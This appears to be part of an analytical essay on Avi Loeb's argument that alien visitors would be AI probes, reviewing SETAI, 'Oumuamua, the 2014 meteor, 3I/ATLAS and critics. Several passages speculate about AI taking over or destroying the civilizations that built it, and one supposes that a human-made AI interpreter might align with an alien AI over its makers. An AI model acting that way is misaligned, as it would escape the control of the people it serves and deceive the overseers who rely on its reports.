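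Astronomers made this mistake with 2020 SO, a rocket stage launched in 1966 that they first classified as an asteroid. Sunlight pushed it noticeably, which Loeb cites as evidence that telescopes can tell thin artificial objects from rocks. Lazio is more cautious, noting that astronomers took the spectrum that helped identify the rocket only because its orbit already looked odd, and that they will not have time to do this for most of the objects Rubin finds.

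A working probe might be easier to recognise, because it could transmit, change course or give off heat. But a radio beam like Voyager's is so narrow that the chance of Earth lying within it at any moment is only about 1 in 50,000. A laser beam would be narrower still.

Lazio calculates that a dead 10-kilogram object reaching a planet or moon at 50 kilometres per second would hit with the energy of about 3 tonnes of TNT and leave a crater. Worlds with little or no air would not slow the object down, which weakens Loeb's suggestion in *Interstellar* that debris would last best there. A working probe could land gently, but Lazio thinks an artifact much older than a million years might be hard to recognise.

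### SETAI

On 13 September 2026, Loeb proposed a search for extraterrestrial artificial intelligence (SETAI) in his essay *Defining a New Research Frontier on the Search for Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*. He started from current worries about AI on Earth, according to *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026), published by the Brazilian site Portal Vigília. His starting points included a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow development of the most advanced systems.

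Loeb reasons that a civilization might build AI far more capable than itself soon after inventing radio and computers. The AI could then take over its decisions, science and expansion. Its makers might die out, lose importance or live alongside the machines. In any of these cases, the civilization would be mainly biological for only a short part of its technological history. For example, if living beings ran it for 200 years after inventing radio and machines ran it for the next million, an observer at a random time in that history would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding living beings in charge. That result depends on the assumed million years, and there is no known machine civilization to base that figure on.

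Loeb uses this to explain why nobody has detected a signal. Civilizations might stop producing the signals that SETI looks for, rather than destroy themselves soon after inventing radio, as some people fear. Advanced machines might lack curiosity, a need for company or any wish to talk to other species. They might also communicate in ways that humans cannot detect. Loeb mentions quantum phenomena, gravitational waves and even dark matter. Portal Vigília points out that there is no evidence that such technologies are possible.

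A civilization would have little reason to stop using radio just because its members were machines, since radio works equally well for machines and living beings. Narrow beams would make signals harder to intercept, but either might use them to save power. The suggestion that machines lack curiosity is also hard to reconcile with Loeb's case for expecting probes, since in 2021 he pictured AI hardware "seeking information about the habitable region around the Sun." Self-copying probes could spread without curiosity, but somebody would still have needed a reason to launch the first one.

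A search for machines that do not communicate would have to use evidence they produce anyway. Loeb has suggested looking for objects without a comet's tail that sunlight pushes away from the Sun. Lazio lists unusual orbits, spectra and shapes, as well as waste heat, which every working machine gives off. Heat would be most revealing if a probe had its own power source, because a probe that ran only on sunlight would release no more energy than it had absorbed.

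### What would finding nothing show?

The value of a null result depends on how likely the search was to find a probe if one was there. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a probe is in some region, and searches it with instruments that would find the probe 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If a probe would be so well hidden that the search would find it only 1% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance from 10% to 9.9%.

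Indifferent probes are easier to test for than stealthy ones. A probe that ignores humanity has no reason to hide, so it would reflect sunlight, and a good enough survey could find it. A probe built to avoid detection might escape every survey. Anyone who assumes perfect stealth can therefore explain any failure to find probes, so the assumption makes the claim that they are here untestable without giving any reason to believe it.

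Null results are most useful when they rule out particular objects, such as everything wider than 10 metres within a stated distance. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) expects better instruments to set limits on smaller artifacts and weaker heat. Those limits are still loose, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* cites an argument that the failure to find probes 1 to 10 metres across is unsurprising because so little of the solar system has been explored. The lack of discoveries so far is therefore weak evidence against small, quiet probes, though it is much stronger evidence against probes that try to attract attention.

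### Planning for contact

In *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*, Loeb (2021) argued that finding a probe would need different rules from receiving a signal, because a device near Earth could respond almost at once. With signals, each exchange would take almost nine years even with Alpha Centauri, which leaves time to think.

Loeb advised beginning with instruments that only receive, gathering as much data as possible, and watching how the object reacts to ordinary human activities. People should then weigh the risks and benefits of each way of engaging with it. He thought that a small team of researchers should not make these choices alone, and that the United Nations should write the rules before anyone needs them. He also expected people to make some decisions in real time, because nobody can predict how the object will behave. The rules would therefore need to establish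 in advance who may make those quick decisions.

SETI researchers have their own rules for announcing a discovery. Cooper (2026) reports in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes* that the revised rules call for disclosure soon after scientists have verified a discovery. Finding an object also raises the problem of who may touch it. Lazio notes that private companies may become able to reach and retrieve an artifact, and might want it for profit or simply to own it. Observing passively works only if everyone who can reach the object agrees to wait.

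Loeb also suggested people might need their own AI to work out what an alien AI intends. He compared the task to breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. However, the codebreakers knew the messages were in German and could often guess what some were about. People studying an alien machine would have neither advantage. AI could still help find patterns in its behaviour or transmissions, but working out what they mean would take something both sides know, such as mathematics or physics.

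Loeb's idea that human-made and alien AI might be kin makes it riskier to rely on our AI to interpret a visitor. If our AI had more in common with the visitor than with its makers, people would have less reason to trust it as their only interpreter. They would need to check its interpretations independently, for example by testing whether it correctly predicted what the object would do next.

In his column *Our Cosmic Neighborhood*, Loeb suggests that UAP appeared because humans are close to sentient AI, but this would require probes that were already nearby. News of AI progress over the previous ten years would have had to reach a visitor before it set out, so even at almost the speed of light, it could only have come from within about five light-years. The idea also doesn't explain older sightings, which the US Air Force was investigating in the 1940s.

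Loeb's tone about danger changed between 2021 and 2022. In the 2021 protocol, he warned of "catastrophic misinterpretations," citing the Trojan Horse. He said people could misjudge alien AI, not that it would be hostile. In a 2022 article in The Hill about near-Earth probes that might carry AI, he asked whether people should worry about the risk and answered, "Not at all." If the unknown wanted to harm us, he reasoned, it would probably have done so long ago.

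That reasoning works only for visitors that have been here a long time and could have attacked. A probe that arrived last year has no such record, and one that was waiting for humans to build advanced AI might behave differently once they had. A machine could also do harm without hostile intent, for instance by copying itself using material that people need. Loeb's practical advice hardly changed, since in both years he recommended collecting good data and using AI to interpret it, but the 2021 warning gives a better reason for keeping a safe distance while doing so.

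## How have scientists and reviewers responded?

Most of Loeb's critics object to his claims about particular objects. Few have disputed his argument that visitors would probably be machines, and several well-known astronomers hold a similar view.

### The claim about machines

Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, told Curiosmos that any aliens people discover will probably be AI, mainly because machines can design successively better machines, while biological evolution is slow. Like Steven Dick's thesis, his argument concerns which kind of intelligence will be common and doesn't address what would travel between stars.

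Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that biological intelligence may last only a few thousand years after technology appears, while its machines could last for billions. Loeb later used the same reasoning in his case for SETAI.

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, agrees that machines are suited to interstellar travel but doubts that many civilizations survive long enough to send them. In a 2024 paper quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), he wrote that a machine civilization would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration." He also proposed that AI may destroy most civilizations within 100 to 200 years, before they settle a second planet. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, found this too pessimistic because AI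 might also help a civilization spread.

A year later, in *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) offered a different explanation for the silence. Garrett assumes that a civilization's technology improves exponentially and that others can detect it only while it is between two levels, *K*min and *K*max. It stays detectable for a time of ln(*K*max/*K*min)/*α*, where *α* is the growth rate. Garrett takes the upper level to be a million times the lower, which is about 20 doublings. The detectable period is therefore about 500 years if technology doubles every 25 years, but only about 20 years if AI cuts the doubling time to one year.

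This model is a bigger problem for radio searches than for Loeb's search for probes. A civilization may replace its transmitters, but the probes it launched long ago keep their original technology and still reflect sunlight after they stop working. Garrett mentions a similar possibility, that beacons could keep running after their makers have moved on to other technology.

The preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives a fuller account of why machines would travel. Its author, Sergey Ivliev, has a doctorate in mathematical economics and founded environmental consultancies, according to Tomaswick's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026). Ivliev asks what happens once AI can run and extend a civilization's industry in space without supplies from home. Such a civilization could send out probes as a backup against disaster. A 10-kilogram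 probe moving at 1% of light speed would have 4.5 × 10¹³ joules (12.5 gigawatt-hours) of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for that civilization.

Ivliev argues that backups are worthwhile if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *V* is the value of what it would destroy and *c* is the cost of the probes. The inequality omits the chance that the backup works. If only one programme in a thousand could rebuild anything, the expected benefit would be a thousand times smaller. With probes this cheap, launching them might still be worthwhile, but only for a civilization that cares about being rebuilt elsewhere.

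Ivliev expects the same kind of visitor as Loeb, except that he thinks some probes would carry genomes or embryos. But he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about whether any have come. Because probes would be so cheap and useful, he thinks the lack of any clear artifact suggests that no old civilization within reach of the Sun ever became able to build them.

Direct opposition to the AI claim is hard to find. The closest is an argument by the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, which Ivliev describes and partly rejects. Popov holds that civilizations will hand their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in spreading across the Galaxy for prestige or romance. That would make visitors rarer, but it gives no reason to expect living ones. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter, reviewing Loeb's earlier book *Extraterrestrial* in Inference (2021), complained that Loeb gives no reasoning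 for his claim that people will probably find relics before they meet a living civilization, but Loeb's essays do offer some reasoning.

The agreement among these writers is weaker support than it looks. They all extrapolate from one example, humanity's recent progress with computers, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### 'Oumuamua

'Oumuamua sped away from the Sun slightly faster than gravity alone could explain. Comets often do this because escaping gas pushes them, but nobody saw gas or dust around 'Oumuamua. In 2018 Loeb and Shmuel Bialy, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed that sunlight was pushing it, and that it might be a light sail.

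If sunlight caused 'Oumuamua's extra acceleration, the object would have to be very thin. At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight presses on a dark surface with about 4.5 millionths of a newton per square metre. 'Oumuamua's extra acceleration, scaled to that distance, was about 4.9 millionths of a metre per second squared. Dividing the pressure by the acceleration gives 0.9 kilograms per square metre, the mass of a sheet of water about a millimetre thick. A perfect mirror could be twice as heavy, but a rock 100 metres thick would be about 200,000 times too heavy.

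Loeb also relied on the object's shininess. Scientific American reported that it was at least ten times as reflective as typical space rocks, while Sutter puts its reflectivity at around 0.1, which is higher than a typical comet's but far too low for a good sail. Telescopes measured only the sunlight it reflected, and a small bright object can reflect as much as a large dark one. The Spitzer space telescope did not detect the object's heat, which limits its size but leaves a wide range of possible reflectivities.

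The tumbling is harder for Loeb to explain. 'Oumuamua turned about once every eight hours, and Sutter points out that a thin sail would vanish from view whenever it was edge-on to Earth. Loeb's calculation also assumes that the sail always faced the Sun.

Natural explanations have problems too. In 2021 Alan Jackson and Steven Desch of Arizona State University suggested that 'Oumuamua was a chip of nitrogen ice from a planet like Pluto. Loeb and his student Amir Siraj replied that the Galaxy does not contain enough nitrogen ice. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that cosmic rays had made hydrogen inside ordinary water ice, and that the Sun's warmth had released it. The telescopes that observed 'Oumuamua would not have detected the hydrogen. Loeb and Thiem Hoang answered that the escaping hydrogen would cool the ice and weaken the effect.

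Astronomers have since found more than a dozen "dark comets" in the solar system, objects that, like 'Oumuamua, accelerate without a visible tail. If these are natural, the feature that made 'Oumuamua look artificial is not rare. Loeb responded with an essay called "Dark Comets Might be Spacecraft" (June 2025), according to his own list. 'Oumuamua is now too far away to observe, so nobody can settle the matter. Most astronomers prefer hydrogen from ice, or something like it, because it explains the acceleration with ingredients they know exist.

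Loeb admits that he had light sails in mind because of his work on Breakthrough Starshot. He told Scientific American that this is normal, since people began listening for alien radio only after they invented it themselves. He also proposed a test. If 'Oumuamua belonged to a population of objects on random paths, the Rubin Observatory should find about one a month, and spacecraft could photograph some of them up close.

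### The 2014 meteor

On 8 January 2014, US government sensors recorded a fireball north of Papua New Guinea. Siraj and Loeb calculated that it was moving at about 60 kilometres per second relative to the Sun. An object moving faster than 42 kilometres per second at Earth's distance from the Sun escapes the solar system, so they concluded that the fireball came from another star. In 2022 US Space Command told NASA that the data were accurate enough to support that conclusion.

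The Space Review noted that other scientists have found that these sensors tend to overestimate speeds. The meteor specialists Peter Brown and Jiří Borovička argued in 2023 that an ordinary stony meteor would fit the record if it entered the atmosphere at around 20 kilometres per second instead of the reported 45. Outsiders cannot check the sensors' margin of error because the details are classified.

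Loeb also used the meteor's speed to argue that it was unusually tough, and possibly artificial. Air pressure on a meteor increases with the square of its speed, so at 20 kilometres per second the pressure when it broke up would have been only a fifth of what Loeb calculated, and the meteor need not have been especially strong.

In June 2023 Loeb's expedition dragged a magnetic sled across the sea floor and brought up hundreds of tiny metallic spheres, or spherules. In a preprint that August, the team singled out five that it thought came from outside the solar system, based on their unusually large amounts of beryllium, lanthanum and uranium.

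Patricio Gallardo, a physicist at the University of Chicago, replied that the spherules' composition resembled coal ash, which ships and power stations have spread widely. Loeb's team compared more elements and rejected this explanation. In September 2025, Loeb was still arguing that the spherules ["are Not Common Terrestrial Materials."](https://) But an unfamiliar mix of elements would not show that they came from another star. Isotope ratios unlike any in the solar system would be much better evidence.

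Where the meteor fell is also in doubt. Benjamin Fernando of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues reported in 2024 that a ground vibration Loeb's team had linked to the meteor probably came from a truck on a nearby road. Sound recordings from other stations placed the fireball more than 160 kilometres from the search area. Loeb replied that the search had relied mainly on the government's satellite coordinates. Even if those were right, ocean currents would have carried small spherules away as they sank, and similar spherules from other sources are common on the sea floor. Undark reported that some scientists see no way to link the spherules Loeb's team collected to the 2014 fireball.

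### 3I/ATLAS

The ATLAS survey telescope in Chile found 3I/ATLAS in July 2025. Within weeks, Loeb and two colleagues had drafted a paper on whether it might be a spaceship. Spaceweather.com reviewed the draft in *Is Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Tech?* (2025). Loeb then built his case on a list of anomalies that grew from 18 in January 2026 to 22 by March.

3I/ATLAS travelled around the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets, on a path within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit. IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* (2026) gives Loeb's estimate of the odds as 0.2%. The arithmetic is right, because the probability for a randomly oriented orbit is (1 − cos 5°)/2, or 0.19%. But an equally close alignment in the same direction as the planets would have looked just as suspicious, and counting both directions doubles the probability. Loeb also picked this feature after seeing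 the object, and anyone who examines 100 independent features of a comet should expect about one to have odds of 1% or less.

Loeb also pointed out that the object passed fairly close to Mars and Jupiter, and that the Sun hid it from Earth when it was closest to the Sun. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society in New England, objects in a blog post that Loeb had earlier found 'Oumuamua suspicious for coming near Earth. If both approaching Earth and avoiding it are signs of intent, almost no path could be evidence against the idea.

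In January 2026 Loeb connected the object to AI in his essay "What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?" According to IBTimes UK's *Avi Loeb Sparks Global Storm*, he considered whether an alien AI might be inside the object or acting through it. As evidence, he cited the same list of anomalies and a new one from Hubble images taken that month, three small jets spaced 120 degrees apart. Even if the jets were artificial, their spacing would not show whether an AI controlled them, because a simple mechanism could produce the same pattern.

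Loeb rated 3I/ATLAS at 4 on the Loeb Scale, which he and his colleagues introduced in 2025. The scale runs from 0, for an object that is clearly natural, to 10, for confirmed alien technology with the gravest consequences for humanity. A 4 is meant to indicate that an object has enough anomalies to justify checking whether it is technology. Loeb could therefore give 3I/ATLAS that rating while conceding, as The Jerusalem Post reported, that it was "much more likely" to be a natural comet.

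Observations soon suggested that 3I/ATLAS was a comet. In August 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope detected a cloud of gas around it with about eight times as much carbon dioxide as water. In the autumn the MeerKAT radio telescope in South Africa detected hydroxyl, which forms when sunlight breaks up water. NASA announced at a press conference on 19 November that the object was a comet. Seligman, who had worked on the hydrogen explanation for 'Oumuamua, said that several telescopes had detected ["classical signatures of cometary activity."](https://) Richard Moissl, head of the European Space Agency's planetary defence office, saw nothing unusual in the data.

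In *The scientific case for the existence of intelligent alien life*, Loeb complained that experts had insisted on "a familiar water-rich comet" and had behaved like AI systems limited to their training data. He had a point about the early predictions, since the object's carbon dioxide did turn out to be unusual. But a comet from another star may well have formed under different conditions from the Sun's comets, so a strange composition is poor evidence of engineering.

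Radio astronomers also searched for transmissions from the object. They found none with the Allen Telescope Array in California in July 2025. In December, when the object was near its closest to Earth, Breakthrough Listen observed it with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia and would have detected a steady narrow-band transmitter of about 0.1 watts, weaker than a mobile phone. These searches rule out a beacon broadcasting at the time on the frequencies they covered. They would have missed a probe that was silent or aimed its beam elsewhere.

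In essays from March 2026, when the object was fading from view, Loeb put its mass at about a billion tonnes and listed a high abundance of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as another anomaly. Ice that forms at very low temperatures tends to be rich in deuterium, so the high abundance may be a clue to where the comet formed.

The mass also makes 3I/ATLAS an odd candidate for an AI probe. Before the Sun's gravity pulled it in, the object was moving at 58 kilometres per second. At that speed, a billion tonnes has a kinetic energy of about 1.7 × 10²¹ joules, almost three years of humanity's energy use. Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe would travel 50 times as fast with less than a ten-millionth of that energy. Loeb has suggested that technology might hitchhike on a natural object, which would avoid this problem. If so, evidence that 3I/ATLAS is a comet would no longer count against a probe, and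 only a close look at its surface could rule one out.

### Reviews of *Interstellar*

Reviewers of *Interstellar* mostly passed over the AI claim. Kirkus Reviews briefly noted that Loeb wants people to welcome visitors even if they are "just hardware and AI." Kirkus found some intriguing insights in the book but judged it to be "mostly for fellow believers."

Publishers Weekly called it an "implausible treatise" and was unconvinced by Loeb's comparison of the search for aliens to a search for lost car keys, in which more effort makes success more likely. The comparison assumes that aliens exist, since people looking for their keys already know the keys exist.

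Undark's reviewer made this criticism at greater length. Nobody knows how life began on Earth, so nobody knows how rare it is, and the reviewer thought Loeb mentioned the possibility that life is rare without taking it seriously. The reviewer quoted his view that scientists smarter than Einstein probably lived on another planet, and that their civilization launched probes a billion years ago, as an example of an idea that goes further than the data. The reviewer also found the book rambling, but praised what Loeb says about secret government data and about academics who discourage new ideas.

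The Space Review described Loeb as undaunted by critics who know more about planetary science than he does, and sometimes perplexed that others do not see what he sees. It quoted a scientist who, commenting on the spherule expedition, said that a team that knows what it is looking for is prone to confirmation bias.

### Complaints about his methods, and his answers

Other astronomers accuse Loeb of making exotic claims on little evidence and of publicizing them before peer review, according to Associated Press' *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked to lead* (2026). The light-sail paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so the second charge does not apply to it. The charge fits his work on 3I/ATLAS better, since he published more than 100 essays with the object's name in the title between July 2025 and April 2026, often within days of new data. NZ Skeptics' *Avi Loeb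 Strikes Again* (2025) suggests that reporters keep coming back to him because talk of alien visitors attracts readers.

Critics also say Loeb harms the field he wants to promote. SETI researchers have spent decades trying to separate their work from UFO stories, and Scientific American reported fears that his claims about 'Oumuamua would undo some of that progress. Chris Lintott, an astronomer at Oxford, warned that the alien hypothesis about 3I/ATLAS could distract researchers. Desch adds that Loeb shuns the established search for life beyond Earth. These complaints concern attention and credibility more than money. Private donors fund the Galileo Project and most of SETI, so the two could compete for funds, but Loeb's publicity might also attract donors who would otherwise have given nothing.

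Loeb replies that astronomers refuse to look for evidence. In *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) argue that scientists demand extraordinary evidence while denying the funds to collect it. They contrast the more than $10 billion planned for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a telescope that will look for signs of life on other planets, with the almost total lack of federal money for SETI since Congress ended NASA's programme in 1993. They also cite a survey in which 58.2% of astrobiologists thought that intelligent aliens probably exist.

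Many SETI researchers would agree about the funding. The funding argument is a weaker defence of Loeb's claims about 3I/ATLAS, because astronomers observed that object with Hubble, Webb, spacecraft at Mars and several radio telescopes. The lack of a spacecraft ready to fly out and meet it is a gap, but the data they collected were good enough to identify a comet.

Loeb also told Scientific American that his harshest critics online were "relatively mediocre scientists," and that young researchers stay away from SETI because they fear for their careers. Sutter, who rejects the light sail idea, thinks the point about careers deserves attention. Skeptic's *Interstellar Interlopers* reports that Loeb's admirers find him fearless and that he has inspired students to take up science.

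Loeb's White House appointment in 2026 revived the argument. Desch told the Associated Press that the appointment cast doubt on the whole effort. According to STV News' *White House picks controversial alien theorist to lead UFO council*, Sean Kirkpatrick, a physicist who used to investigate UAP at the Pentagon, said that Loeb lacks national security experience and that his choice of team suggests more interest in fringe theories than in hard science. Loeb said he would start from the assumption that UAP are made by humans.

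Michael Shermer, a prominent sceptic on the council, told Scientific American that most of its members are more open than he is to exotic explanations (*The White House goes all in on aliens*). UFO research groups were cautiously positive. In *White House appoints Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb*, David quotes Mark Rodeghier of the Center for UFO Studies as saying the council may have little practical value unless it gets a clear mandate and access to relevant data. The council so far has no access to classified material.

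### Do the three cases count against the AI claim?

If 'Oumuamua, the 2014 meteor and 3I/ATLAS were all natural, none of them was a visitor in Loeb's sense, so they provide no evidence about what visitors are like. Someone who thought that 90% of visitors would be machines would have no reason to change that estimate. Even if Loeb had been right about 'Oumuamua and the meteor, they would have revealed little about AI, because a derelict sail and a fragment of melted metal might never have had a computer aboard.

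These cases are more relevant to whether visitors have come, though three objects are a small sample. Suppose that 'Oumuamua, 3I/ATLAS and the comet Borisov, the second known interstellar object, were a random selection and all natural. The true share of artificial objects could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, because with that share the chance of drawing three natural objects would be about 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). If only one in a million were a working device, a share Loeb has considered, a sample of three would almost certainly include none.

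The disputes give readers a reason to discount Loeb's judgement when he calls something anomalous. That matters for claims that rest on his reading of the data, such as the toughness of the meteor or the meaning of the three jets. It matters much less for his argument that visitors would most likely be machines, because anyone can check how long a journey or a signal to a probe would take.
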